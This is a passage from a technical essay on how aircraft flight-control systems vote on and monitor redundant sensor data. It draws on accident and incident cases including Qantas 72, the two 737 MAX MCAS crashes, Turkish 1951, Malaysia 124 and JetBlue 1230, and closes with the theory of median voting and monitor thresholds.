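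Further disagreements followed, until none of the three computers could run normal law. The ATSB expected that if the failure happened again, the same sequence would end normal law after two pitch-downs. The monitoring could therefore limit the number of full-strength pitch-downs, but it could not prevent the first one.

### Why reviews, analysis and simulation missed the flaw

Airbus's safety assessment listed a "pitch-down command on the elevators that cannot be counteracted by the crew" and classified it as hazardous. Regulators required such an event to have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million per flight hour, and Airbus set itself a stricter target of 1 in a billion.

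The assessment found that a false angle could cause this only if two ADIRUs sent wrong angles at the same time. Airbus used failure analyses from the ADIRU manufacturers to calculate that the probability of this was below its target. It also considered faults in a single unit, including spikes, and concluded that the algorithm could handle them all. Airbus knew that angle-of-attack spikes occurred on many flights, but it had seen very few on any one flight.

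Northrop Grumman's failure analysis did not correct this assumption. It examined components one at a time and estimated the rates of ten kinds of wrong output. One of these, "indeterminate output", was broad enough to include repeated spikes, but the analysis did not mention them.

Peer reviews and simulations missed the same flaw. Airbus wrote the specification in a formal graphical language and generated simulation software directly from it. This let engineers test the design before building the computers and reduced the risk of programming errors. But a simulation shows only what happens with the inputs engineers choose. The written requirement was that the aircraft behave acceptably if one of the three measured angles rose or fell steadily. Engineers had no reason to try two spikes 1.2 seconds apart unless they already suspected the flaw.

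The ATSB thought that engineers could probably have found the flaw by working through all types of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially at the change from one mode to the next. This would have been a very large task for the whole flight control system but a reasonable one for a small, safety-critical change. The investigators could not establish how far Airbus had done this in 1991 and 1992. They doubted that the automated safety analysis available in 2011 would have found the flaw, because it still started from known and fairly simple equipment failures.

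### How rare the accident was

The two pitch-downs on this flight are the only ones known to have been caused by false data from one ADIRU in the A330 and A340 fleet's 28 million flight hours. The ATSB counted them as one event and put the rate at less than 3.6 in 100 million flight hours, within the limit for a hazardous failure. It judged that the flaw was very unlikely to have caused a worse accident. The anti pitch-up function does not operate at approach speeds, and below 500 ft the other protection waits two seconds before acting. Step 2 would reject the unit before a spike could last that long.

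One event is weak evidence for a rate, though. The usual 95% confidence interval for a count of one runs from about 0.03 to 5.6. Over 28 million hours, the upper end is about 2 events per 10 million hours, twice the permitted rate.

The ADIRU fault was also very rare. The ATSB knew of only three cases in 128 million hours of LTN-101 operation. Two of them involved the same unit, out of more than 8,000 built, which pointed to a slight weakness in its hardware. That unit first failed this way in September 2006, on the same aircraft. The crew received false stall warnings for 30 minutes, but the flight path was unaffected. The unit worked normally after a restart, so it stayed in service.

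### The redesign

Eight days after the accident, Airbus told crews to switch off both parts of an ADIRU if its inertial part reported a fault. When a different LTN-101 ADIRU developed the same fault on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off its air data part after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down.

Airbus then changed the algorithm. The new version still averages angles 1 and 2, but it has no 1.2-second memory period, so it no longer accepts an unchecked sample. It also monitors each angle for oscillation and, if it finds a problem, rejects that ADIRU's air data for the rest of the flight. The old version could receive dozens of false readings from one unit without ever rejecting it, because each spike ended within a second. Qantas's A330s had the new software by November 2009.

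A wider review found weaknesses in how the A330 and A340 handled spikes in several other quantities, but they were minor and mattered only if one ADIRU was already out of use. Airbus also reviewed the A320 and A380, and added the lessons about patterns of false data to its guidance for system designers (ATSB, 2011).

The ADIRU was harder to fix because nobody had found the exact cause. Northrop Grumman tried comparing the labels and values the unit sent with those it should have sent. This would have targeted the fault directly, but in testing it interfered with the unit's high-frequency tasks. The company instead made the loop test more sensitive, so that the unit would stop sending air data after fewer failed tests. The loop test still uses a dummy message, so it would catch a repeat of the fault only if the fault also disturbed that message, as it probably did briefly at the start of the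 failure on Qantas 72.

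## Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302: one vane with no cross-check

The A330 on Qantas 72 had three angle-of-attack readings and a faulty rule for combining them. The Boeing 737 MAX had two angle-of-attack vanes, but a function that could move its horizontal stabiliser used only one of them on any given flight. On Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian 302, the vane in use gave a reading that was far too high, while the other vane worked throughout. Lion Air 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

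### What MCAS was for

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX is a version of the older 737 with larger engines. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report on Lion Air 610 (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019), the new engines and their casings were likely to change how hard a pilot has to pull in a tight manoeuvre. Certification requires that the pull not get lighter as the aircraft approaches a stall, so MCAS moved the stabiliser nose-down at high angles of attack to make the pilot pull harder. It also made the MAX handle so much like the previous 737 that pilots could switch to it without simulator training.

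In the aircraft as first delivered, MCAS worked like this:

1. It could act only with the flaps up and the autopilot off.
2. A flight control computer compared the angle of attack with a threshold that depended on Mach number.
3. If the angle was above the threshold, the computer moved the stabiliser nose-down, by up to 2.5° at low Mach numbers and 0.65° at high ones. The full 2.5° took about nine seconds.
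4. When the angle fell below a lower threshold, the computer moved the stabiliser back.
5. If a pilot pressed the electric trim switch on the control wheel, MCAS stopped. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, it could start again from step 2.

Boeing assumed in step 5 that the pilot would hold the switch until the aircraft was fully back in trim. If the high angle was real, lowering the nose would soon reduce the angle and end the cycle, but if the vane was stuck on a high reading, the cycle could repeat indefinitely. The FAA (2020) noted that each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. If the pilot reversed only part of each movement, the aircraft would therefore end up further nose-down every time.

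On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops the stabiliser from trimming nose-down. MCAS had to trim nose-down while the pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled this safeguard whenever MCAS was active.

The MAX has two flight control computers, and only one of them ran MCAS on each flight. The left one ran it on the first flight after power-up, and the two then alternated. Each computer used the angle of attack from the ADIRU on its own side, which relied on the vane on that side. A false reading from the left vane could therefore trigger MCAS on one flight but not on the next.

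### From 0.6° to 2.5°

When Boeing first assessed the hazards of MCAS in a simulator in late 2012, the function could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6°. Flight tests later showed that the aircraft needed a larger correction near a stall at low speed, and in March 2016 Boeing raised the limit at low Mach numbers to 2.5°. The stabiliser can tilt only 4.2° nose-down from its position in line with the fuselage, so two uncorrected 2.5° movements from there would take it to the stop.

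Boeing reviewed its hazard ratings after the change and left them as they were. It argued that MCAS was most dangerous at high Mach numbers, where the limit had hardly changed. Boeing also told the investigators that pilots had tried the larger low-speed movement in the simulator and rated it minor. But KNKT concluded that the simulator tests had never covered a movement of 2.5°.

Boeing gave the new limit to the FAA's flight-test staff and included it in a system description, but did not update the stabiliser safety assessment. KNKT thought the FAA's flight control specialists might not have known about the change.

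### A repaired sensor with a 21° error

Shortly before the Lion Air accident, a connection in the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor failed in the cold. The left ADIRU detected the fault and marked its data invalid, and warning flags replaced the speed and altitude on the captain's display. On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar replaced the sensor. The replacement sent a false angle that the ADIRU treated as valid.

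The replacement had come off another 737 in 2017, and Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had fitted it with a new vane. Inside the sensor, two devices called resolvers turn the vane's rotation into electrical signals. One supplies the ADIRU, which in turn supplies MCAS. The other supplies the computer that operates the stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. To calibrate the sensor, a technician locks the vane at its zero position and turns each resolver until a meter reads 45°.

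Xtra's meter had a "relative" mode, which subtracts a stored angle from every reading. If a technician left this mode on by mistake, both resolvers could have the same error, and the final test with the same meter would not reveal it. Investigators reproduced a 25° error this way at Xtra. KNKT concluded that miscalibration at Xtra was the most likely cause of the 21° error on the Lion Air aircraft. Such an error is a common-mode failure inside a single sensor, so comparing the two resolvers would not have exposed it.

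The installation test should have caught the sensor's error. The engineer in Denpasar did not have the recommended test fixture, so used an approved alternative: moving the vane to its upper, middle and lower positions and reading each angle from a computer. When Boeing and US investigators tried this method on a sensor with a deliberate 33° error, the computer showed −31.9° at the middle position, where the limit was ±5°. The Denpasar engineer said the test was satisfactory but had not recorded the values, and supplied photographs that turned out to be of a different aircraft. KNKT could not establish whether the engineer had done the test properly.

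### The flight from Denpasar to Jakarta

The aircraft left for Jakarta that evening. The left stick shaker started just after takeoff and continued for about 96 minutes, until landing. Once the flaps were up, MCAS began trimming nose-down. The crew took about 3 minutes 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to find a remedy. At 14:28:08 UTC the captain used the cutout switches, which disconnect the electric motor driving the stabiliser. When the captain turned the motor back on a few minutes later, the nose-down trimming resumed almost at once. The captain switched the motor off again, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

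After landing, the captain reported that the two sides' airspeeds and altitudes disagreed, but did not report the stick shaker or the use of the cutout switches. The engineer in Jakarta flushed the pressure lines, cleaned an electrical connector and released the aircraft.

An AOA DISAGREE message could have directed the engineer to the vane. It was meant to appear when the two vanes differed by at least 10° for 10 seconds, but the display software activated it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. About 20% of airlines had chosen the indicator, and Lion Air was not one of them. Boeing discovered the software error in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.

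### Lion Air 610

The aircraft took off from Jakarta the next morning, at 23:20 UTC on 28 October. The left vane already read about 21° higher than the right, and the difference stayed the same until the end of the flight. This was the first flight after power-up, so MCAS was using the left vane.

When the flaps had fully retracted at 23:22:33, the stabiliser moved nose-down for 10 seconds, from 6.1 to 3.8 trim units. One unit is one degree, and zero is fully nose-down. The crew extended the flaps again, which disabled MCAS, but retracted them three minutes later.

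From 23:25:27 MCAS repeatedly trimmed nose-down and the captain repeatedly trimmed back, usually to above 5 units. This kept the aircraft near 5,000 ft for more than five minutes. Then the captain handed control to the first officer, who trimmed back much less. KNKT's record of the last minute shows the result:

| Time (UTC) | Electric trim | Trim units afterwards | Pull on the first officer's column |
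|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | 8 s nose-down | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:08 | 1 s nose-up | 3.5 | |
| 23:31:15 | 3 s nose-down, then 1 s nose-up | 2.9 | 65 lb |
| 23:31:19 | 4 s nose-up | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:27 | 8 s nose-down | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 23:31:36 | 2 s nose-up | 1.3 | |
| 23:31:43 | 4 s nose-down | 0.3 | 93 lb |

US rules allow a design to require a brief two-handed pull of up to 75 lb. The first officer eventually pulled with 103 lb, but the aircraft kept descending. By 23:31:46 it was losing more than 10,000 ft per minute, and the recording ended eight seconds later.

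### Ethiopian 302

Nine days after the Lion Air accident, the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure, which included using the cutout switches, if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trimming. Ethiopian 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi four months later, in clear daylight.

Ethiopian 302's left vane failed suddenly. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2019), the two vanes began to disagree at 05:38:44 UTC, shortly after liftoff. The left reading jumped to 74.5° in less than a second, while the right never exceeded 15.3°. The left stick shaker started, and a few seconds later the recorder registered a change in the left vane's heating.

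MCAS activated at 05:40:00, after the crew had retracted the flaps and the autopilot had disconnected. It moved the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. The pilots trimmed back only to 2.4, and a second activation took the stabiliser to 0.4. They then trimmed up to 2.3 and used the cutout switches, so a third MCAS command had no effect.

The stabiliser was still much further nose-down than where it had started. About two and a half minutes later, the electric motor was working again, and the pilots made two brief nose-up inputs. Five seconds after the second, MCAS moved the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0, and the aircraft dived into the ground. The Ethiopian final report, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, gives repeated, uncommanded nose-down inputs from MCAS as the probable cause.

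### Why the Ethiopian vane failed

Investigators agree that MCAS acted on a false angle-of-attack reading but disagree about what caused it. The Ethiopian investigators blamed electrical problems that had existed since Boeing built the aircraft (Claims Journal, *US Board Says Boeing Max Likely Hit a Bird Before 2019 Crash*, 2023). They said they had found no evidence of a bird strike (WTOP, *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing Max crash*, 2022).

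The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2023), which took part in the investigation, disagreed in its comments on the final Ethiopian report. It concluded that the vane had broken off after hitting an object, most likely a bird, and objected that the report gave no details to support an electrical cause.

The recorded data fit a broken vane well. A sensor that has lost its blade can no longer follow the airflow, and because the blade is heated, its loss would also explain the change in the heating. An electrical fault could in principle produce both signals, but it would have to affect the angle and the heating within seconds of each other, just after takeoff. The NTSB's explanation is simpler, and the published case for an electrical fault is weak.

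The French BEA's objections were about the use of the flight recorders. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that the BEA and the NTSB said the final report ignored or suppressed information from both recorders. It adds that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance had contributed even more to the accident than the plane's design. The NTSB (2022) had already published its comments on the draft separately, because Ethiopia had left them out of the final report.

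### Why Boeing accepted a single sensor

Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" in normal flight. According to KNKT, the rating in more extreme manoeuvres was "hazardous", one step below catastrophic. For a major failure, Boeing did not have to trace the possible causes in a detailed fault analysis or use a second sensor.

The rating depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would notice the unexpected movement, start to respond within three seconds, hold the nose up with the control column and then trim away the force. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would recognise it as a runaway stabiliser, for which they had a memorised procedure. It considered the cutout switches available but not necessary.

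Boeing tested these assumptions by moving the stabiliser in a simulator as MCAS would. It did not simulate a false angle of attack, so the stick shaker did not activate and the test pilots got no warnings about airspeed or altitude. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations, but judged them no worse than a single one because they expected pilots to trim back fully each time.

### What the investigators found wrong

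KNKT found that the Lion Air pilots reacted quickly, but not in the way Boeing had assumed. At the first activation, the captain pulled on the column in less than two seconds but did not use electric trim until the stabiliser had been moving for about 10 seconds. The MCAS failure also did not look like a typical runaway stabiliser. The stabiliser stopped whenever a pilot trimmed and stayed still for five seconds afterwards, and the stick shaker may have drowned out the noise of the trim wheel. The flight manuals did not describe MCAS.

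Boeing had also studied false angle-of-attack readings as part of the air data system. The worst case in that study was the loss of one vane followed by a false reading from the other. This was extremely improbable because it required two independent failures, whereas a single false reading could activate MCAS.

The vane's failure rate matters less to this argument than the severity rating Boeing gave the failure. Boeing counted 25 stick-shaker activations, mostly from angle-of-attack failures, in more than 240 million flight hours on 737s over 17 years. That is about one in 10 million hours, roughly the limit for a hazardous failure. KNKT estimated a rate of one per million sensor hours, ten times that limit, but based it on only the single failure on Lion Air 610 and the MAX fleet's estimated 500,000 flight hours. Both rates are well within the limit of one in 100,000 hours for a major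 failure. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, no rate would have been low enough to justify relying on a single vane.

The FAA and nine other aviation authorities examined the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review, which reported in October 2019. The review found that Boeing had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function in the documents it submitted, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently. It also questioned the assumptions about how pilots respond.

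Boeing replied to the investigators that it uses the same assumptions for all its models, and that these assumptions are consistent with US regulations and FAA guidance. KNKT accepted that they were industry standards. This reasonably defends Boeing's compliance with the guidance, but the two accidents showed that the guidance itself relied too heavily on pilots.

### The vane that MCAS did not use

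The flight control computer could have switched MCAS off whenever the vanes disagreed, without identifying which one was wrong, because the aircraft rarely needs MCAS in ordinary flight. Boeing later made this change.

Comparing the two vanes, using the AOA DISAGREE message's limits of 10° and 10 seconds, would have detected the fault in time on both flights. It would have done so more than a minute before the flaps first came up on Lion Air 610 and about a minute before MCAS first activated on Ethiopian 302. A range check might have rejected the Ethiopian reading of 74.5°, but a fixed 21° error like Lion Air 610's can produce angles that are believable on their own. At one point on that flight, the left vane read 18° and the right −3°.

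The lift relation could also have identified the faulty vane. At 280 knots and 62.3 tonnes, the weight the first officer read out, a 737 MAX with a wing of about 127 m² needs a lift coefficient of only 0.38 in level flight. At an angle high enough to set off the stick shaker, the coefficient would be several times larger, and the accelerometers would immediately have registered lift of several times the aircraft's weight.

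## Three further cases: a radio altimeter, an accelerometer and a flight control computer

Before MCAS, the 737-800's autothrottle also relied on one of two available sensors. In 2009 it reduced the engines of a Turkish Airlines aircraft to idle on approach because one radio altimeter gave a false height. In two other cases, as on Qantas 72, the data went wrong inside a computing unit. A Boeing 777's ADIRU resumed using an accelerometer that had failed four years earlier, and an Airbus A320 pitched down in 2025 after a fault, possibly caused by radiation, in a flight control computer.

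### Turkish Airlines 1951

Flight 1951 from Istanbul crashed just short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol on 25 February 2009. The accident killed four crew members and five passengers and injured 120 people, according to the Dutch Safety Board (2010).

A radio altimeter sends a radio signal to the ground and works out the aircraft's height from how long the echo takes to return. The 737 has two of these altimeters. When the aircraft was at about 1,950 ft, the left one suddenly began to show −8 ft.

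The left altimeter supplied the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to hold a chosen speed. This autothrottle did not compare the heights from the two altimeters. It would switch to the right altimeter only if the left one marked its own data invalid, and the left one did not. The right altimeter was working and supplied the right autopilot, the one in use, so the autothrottle and autopilot were acting on heights almost 2,000 ft apart.

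A rate check could have caught the error, since no aircraft can lose 1,950 ft between consecutive readings. A comparison with the altitude computed from air pressure could also have caught it. A range check would not have helped, because −8 ft is close to what a radio altimeter shows on the runway.

Just before touchdown, the autothrottle normally enters a mode called "retard flare", which brings the engines to idle. The false height triggered this mode at about 10:24. Idle thrust looked normal at first because the aircraft needed to lose both height and speed, after air traffic control had brought it in high and close to the runway. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the final report, the autopilot kept raising the nose to hold the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the descent path. This used up speed that the idling engines could not replace.

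According to the timeline in AeroSafety World (2010), the aircraft slowed through 144 knots at 750 ft. The stick shaker started 24 seconds later, at 460 ft. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the autothrottle was still in its landing mode and moved them back to idle. By the time the captain had applied full thrust, the aircraft was too low to recover.

The same altimeter had malfunctioned twice before, according to AVweb's *Faulty Altimeter Downed Boeing 737, Investigators Say*. The flight data recorder, which held eight flights, showed both earlier faults, and the aircraft landed safely each time. The fault was therefore recurring, and whether it caused harm depended on when it appeared and how soon somebody restored thrust.

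A week after the accident, the Board urged Boeing to stress an existing instruction not to use the autopilot and autothrottle for approach and landing with a faulty radio altimeter. This helps only if the crew knows the altimeter is faulty. Boeing had already developed an autothrottle computer that compared the two radio altimeter heights and blocked the landing mode if they differed by more than 20 ft, but this computer did not fit some older 737s, including the one in the accident. Boeing later produced a version for those aircraft, and the FAA made it mandatory.

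### Malaysia Airlines 124

On 1 August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing out of Perth on autopilot, bound for Kuala Lumpur. According to the ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), a low-airspeed message appeared at about 38,000 ft, and the slip indicator, which shows sideways acceleration, moved fully to the right. The speed display then showed the aircraft close to its maximum speed and its stall speed at the same time.

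The corrupted quantity was acceleration. An accelerometer measures along only one direction, and the 777's ADIRU had six, mounted at different angles. The reading of each one is

f_i = n_i · a

where a is the acceleration acting on the unit and n_i is a vector of length one along that accelerometer's axis. Three readings are enough to calculate a, provided the three axes do not lie in one plane. Every further accelerometer provides a check, because the software can predict its reading from the others. With five working accelerometers the software can identify one that goes wrong. With four it can only detect that one of them is wrong.

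This spare capacity let the unit stay in service after a failure. When accelerometer 5 failed in 2001, the ADIRU recorded the failure and stopped using that sensor. The other five were sufficient, so no one had to repair the unit. Accelerometer 6 failed just before the upset in 2005. The four that still worked could have supplied the correct acceleration, but a software error allowed the readings from accelerometer 5 back into the calculation.

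Johnson and Holloway note in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software* (2007) that this error was in the unit's original software and that testing missed it. According to a pilots' forum post in *ADIRU failure once again?*, the ADIRU was running the fourth version of its software, and other features had suppressed the error in the first three. Years of correct operation therefore showed only that the faulty instructions had not yet taken effect. Testing one failure at a time would not have revealed the error, because it appeared only when a second accelerometer failed after the first.

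The 777 has one ADIRU, with most of the redundancy inside it, and a simpler standby unit, whereas the A330 has three ADIRUs. Once the 777's ADIRU output the false acceleration value, the primary flight computer, the autopilot and other systems used that value.

The autopilot pitched the nose up. The aircraft climbed above 41,000 ft and slowed to 158 knots, and the stick shaker activated, according to an FAA emergency directive quoted in RVS's *B777, anomalous flight behavior and partial Loss of Control*. Another forum thread, *Malaysia Airlines 777 Perth?*, describes what followed. The captain disconnected the autopilot and lowered the nose. The autothrottle then commanded more thrust, and the captain countered it by hand. The aircraft pitched up again and climbed 2,000 ft. The crew tried the left and right autopilots, but with each one the aircraft banked and its nose dropped. Changing autopilots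 could not help because both were using the same false data. The captain flew back to Perth manually and landed safely.

The FAA's directive required airlines to replace the ADIRU software. That addressed the error, but the accident also exposed a drawback of fault tolerance that Johnson and Holloway call failure masking. When fault tolerance hides a unit's first failure, the unit stays in service with less protection against a second.

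### JetBlue 1230

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people on board, was cruising at 35,000 ft in smooth air when the nose dropped without a command from the pilots. The aircraft lost about 100 ft, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, as reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025). Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

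The A320 has two elevator aileron computers, or ELACs, which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. JetBlue's maintenance report, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, lists a pitch fault in ELAC 2 and identifies that computer as the cause. JetBlue replaced the computer.

On 28 November Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls. A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can change a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, which engineers call a single event upset. The upset does no lasting damage to the chip, and the size of the error depends on which bit changes. If a computer stores an elevator angle in steps of 0.01°, a change in the lowest bit alters the angle by 0.01°, while a change in the eleventh-lowest bit alters it by 10.24°.

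Voting between sensors cannot catch this kind of error, because it can occur after the vote even when every sensor is right, so the computer has to check its own calculations. Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, describes the usual defences. Error-correcting memory can repair a changed bit, but it does not cover the processor's registers and cache. The main defence is therefore redundant channels, like those in the A330's flight control computers, since one particle will affect only one of them.

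Software can add another layer of protection. Daniels worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, whose software kept three copies of every critical value, one with all its bits inverted, so 0101 became 1010. If a particle changed one copy, the software could detect the mismatch and restore the value from the other two.

### The A320 recall

Airbus traced the vulnerability to the ELAC B model running software standard L104. In *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025), Airbus told airlines to return to the previous standard, L103+, before the next flight, and estimated three hours of work per aircraft. It warned that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure.

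EASA made the change mandatory the same day, in emergency directive 2025-0268-E. It let aircraft make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where engineers could do the work. According to *Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, about 6,000 aircraft were affected and fewer than 100 were still on the ground by 1 December. In *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026), the FAA estimated that the directive covered 2,007 aircraft in the United States but that only about 550 needed the change.

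Airbus wrote L104 to support the first step of Safety Beyond Standard, a safety programme that brings features of the newer A350 to older types. Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026) lists software that keeps the autopilot available after more kinds of failure, and a limit on how far pilots can raise the nose in alternate law. As on Malaysia 124, a new software version appears to have removed or bypassed protection that earlier versions had.

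EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive in July. It still bans L104 from the affected aircraft but permits other approved ELACs besides those with L103+.

### How strong the case for radiation is

The pitch-down, the injuries and the fault message from ELAC 2 are well established, as is Airbus's discovery of a vulnerability in L104 serious enough to ground thousands of aircraft. The claim that a particle caused this event is an inference.

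According to SIDC, Airbus engineers tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out everything except a radiation upset. This is weaker evidence than a recorded bit flip would be, because the engineers may not have thought of every possible cause. EASA's July directive still describes the ELAC malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB's preliminary report, published on 29 January 2026 while its investigation was continuing, used similar wording about the software design.

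It is also doubtful that the Sun was the source, because SIDC found no burst of solar protons under way on 30 October and considered a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system more likely. The source affects the risk, since solar storms are occasional and airlines can follow forecasts of them, but cosmic rays reach cruising aircraft all the time.

The BEA's notice suggests that the pitch-down happened during a switchover from one ELAC to another. This is compatible with the radiation theory, although AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* presents the two as rival explanations. A particle could have corrupted a value in one computer, and the resulting fault could have triggered the switchover.

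It is also unclear why the checks inside the ELAC did not stop the error. Daniels suspects that L104 introduced a function that the other channel did not cross-check, and that the software kept too few copies of critical data. This would explain why going back to L103+ fixes the problem, but Daniels acknowledges that it is a guess.

### What accident reports can and cannot show

Accident reports can explain a failure best when the aircraft has recorded the fault. On Turkish 1951, the recorder captured the false height and the autothrottle's response, and on Malaysia 124, the ADIRU's memory held a record of a failure from 2001. Investigators could use these records to identify the rule that let the bad data through in each case. Nobody has published a record of the corrupted value on JetBlue 1230, so the explanation for that accident is less certain.

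We can learn much less from such reports about how well a check works overall, because investigators study flights on which the checks failed. If corrupted data reach a check N times and it misses a fraction q of them, the expected number of failures is N × q. We would expect one accident from a check that misses every fault but faces only one, and also from a check that misses one fault in 10,000 and faces 10,000, and the accident report would be much the same in both cases.

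N, the missing number, can be large. Airbus says that its backup airspeed display, which takes over when normal airspeed data are lost or unreliable, activates more than once a day across the fleet. Even one activation a day would add up to about 3,650 in ten years, nearly all of them too uneventful for an accident report. That total would include only faults that the aircraft detected.

The rate of memory errors caused by radiation can be roughly estimated. SIDC cites a University of Surrey figure of about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025, when radiation at cruising altitude was nearly ten times normal. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, an ordinary flight would have about six per hour per gigabyte. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each with one megabyte of such memory and flying ten hours a day, would then have about 360 errors a day. Chips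 vary widely in their sensitivity, so the true figure could be very different, but the estimate supports Daniels's suspicion that upsets are common and that most designs tolerate them. The A380 landing-gear software counted the corruptions it repaired. Published counts of that kind would be much better evidence of how reliable the checks are than another accident report.

Near misses are also easy to overlook. Investigators discovered the two earlier altimeter faults on the Turkish aircraft because the third ended in a crash and they read the recorder. Before reconstructing the flight, Dekker's (2009) *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation*, a study for the Dutch Safety Board, discusses how hindsight affects the way people interpret such warnings. Once people know the outcome, two brief altimeter faults look like obvious warnings, but an airline sees them among many other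 faults that never lead to an accident.

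## What theory says voting and monitoring can guarantee

Accident reports show how particular checks failed, but not how well those checks work overall. Mathematics can establish what a voting rule or monitor guarantees if certain assumptions hold. The most important assumptions are about how many parts fail at once and whether they fail independently.

### The median of three readings

Suppose three sensors measure the same quantity and at most one is faulty. Call the two good readings a and b, with a no larger than b, and the third reading x, which can have any value.

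- If x is below a, the order is x, a, b, and the median is a.
- If x lies between a and b, the median is x.
- If x is above b, the order is a, b, x, and the median is b.

The median therefore always lies between the two good readings. If both are within 0.5° of the true angle of attack, so is the median, even if x is 90°. The computer doesn't have to identify the faulty sensor, and it needs no confirmation time.

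The guarantee no longer holds when two sensors are faulty. If the good sensor reads 2° and the faulty ones read 20° and 25°, the median is 20°. The median would still be correct if the two false readings were on opposite sides of the good one, but sensors that fail from the same cause often err in the same direction.

A median needs 2m + 1 sensors to tolerate m faulty ones. With that many sensors, m + 1 readings are at or above the median, and at most m are faulty, so at least one reading at or above the median is good. By the same argument, at least one reading at or below the median is good, so the median must lie between two good readings.

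### Why two sensors cannot identify the faulty one

Suppose two vanes read 3° and 20°. Either the true angle is 3° and the second vane is faulty, or it is 20° and the first is faulty. The computer receives the same two numbers in both cases, so any rule based only on those numbers gives the same answer in both and is wrong in one of them. To choose correctly, the computer needs other information, such as a validity flag or an estimate from the lift relation.

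Detecting a disagreement is enough if the system can safely stop. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On the Airbus A310, two programs calculate commands for the slats and flaps, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ by more than a threshold after a set delay. The crew can land safely without the system. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red when two programs disagree.

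Some designs replace a rejected sensor's reading with a constant. According to NASA's *System Agreement Failures*, a common choice is the midpoint of the reasonable range. The proof for three readings then shows that the median lies between the good reading and the constant. If the constant is 5°, the good vane reads 3° and the faulty one reads 40°, the median is 5°, which is harmless. But if the aircraft is stalling, with the good vane reading 20° and the faulty one 2°, the median is also 5°, which hides the stall.

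### Thresholds and confirmation times

Raising a monitor's threshold has the same drawback as lengthening its confirmation time: the monitor rejects fewer good sensors but misses more faults.

For illustration, assume that turbulence makes a healthy vane differ from the median by more than 2° a hundred times per flight hour, by more than 3° ten times and by more than 4° once. Assume also that these disagreements last 0.2 seconds on average and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution. The fraction that outlasts a confirmation time of c seconds is then e^(−c/0.2), which gives these results:

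| Threshold | Confirmation time | Good vane rejected about once every | Errors the monitor misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3° | 0.5 s | 1.2 hours | under 3° or shorter than 0.5 s |
| 2° | 1 s | 1.5 hours | under 2° or shorter than 1 s |
| 3° | 1 s | 15 hours | under 3° or shorter than 1 s |
| 4° | 1 s | 150 hours | under 4° or shorter than 1 s |
| 3° | 2 s | 2,200 hours | under 3° or shorter than 2 s |

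Doubling the confirmation time from one second to two makes false rejections about 150 times rarer, but a false reading can then stay in use for two seconds, longer than either function acted during the first pitch-down on Qantas 72. The median limits the harm from one false reading during that time, but a false rejection leaves only two sensors to take the median of.

Thresholds can also make healthy computers disagree. NASA's page describes computers that each take the median of three inputs and block any input too far from it. Suppose the limit is 3° and the readings are 2.1°, about 5° and 7.9°. One computer samples the middle reading at 5.2° and blocks the lowest. Another samples it a moment later at 4.8° and blocks the highest. The two computers are then using different pairs of sensors, and their results may later diverge.

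### Agreement between computers

Redundant computers can check each other's outputs only if they start from the same inputs. Taking the median of the readings each computer receives does not ensure this. Lecture notes from Chalmers (2012), a Swedish university, give an example with three clocks. Clock A reads 10 and clock B reads 11. Clock C is faulty and sends 9 to A but 12 to B. A takes the median of 9, 10 and 11, which is 10, while B takes the median of 10, 11 and 12, which is 11. Both results are within the range of the good readings, but A and B still differ.

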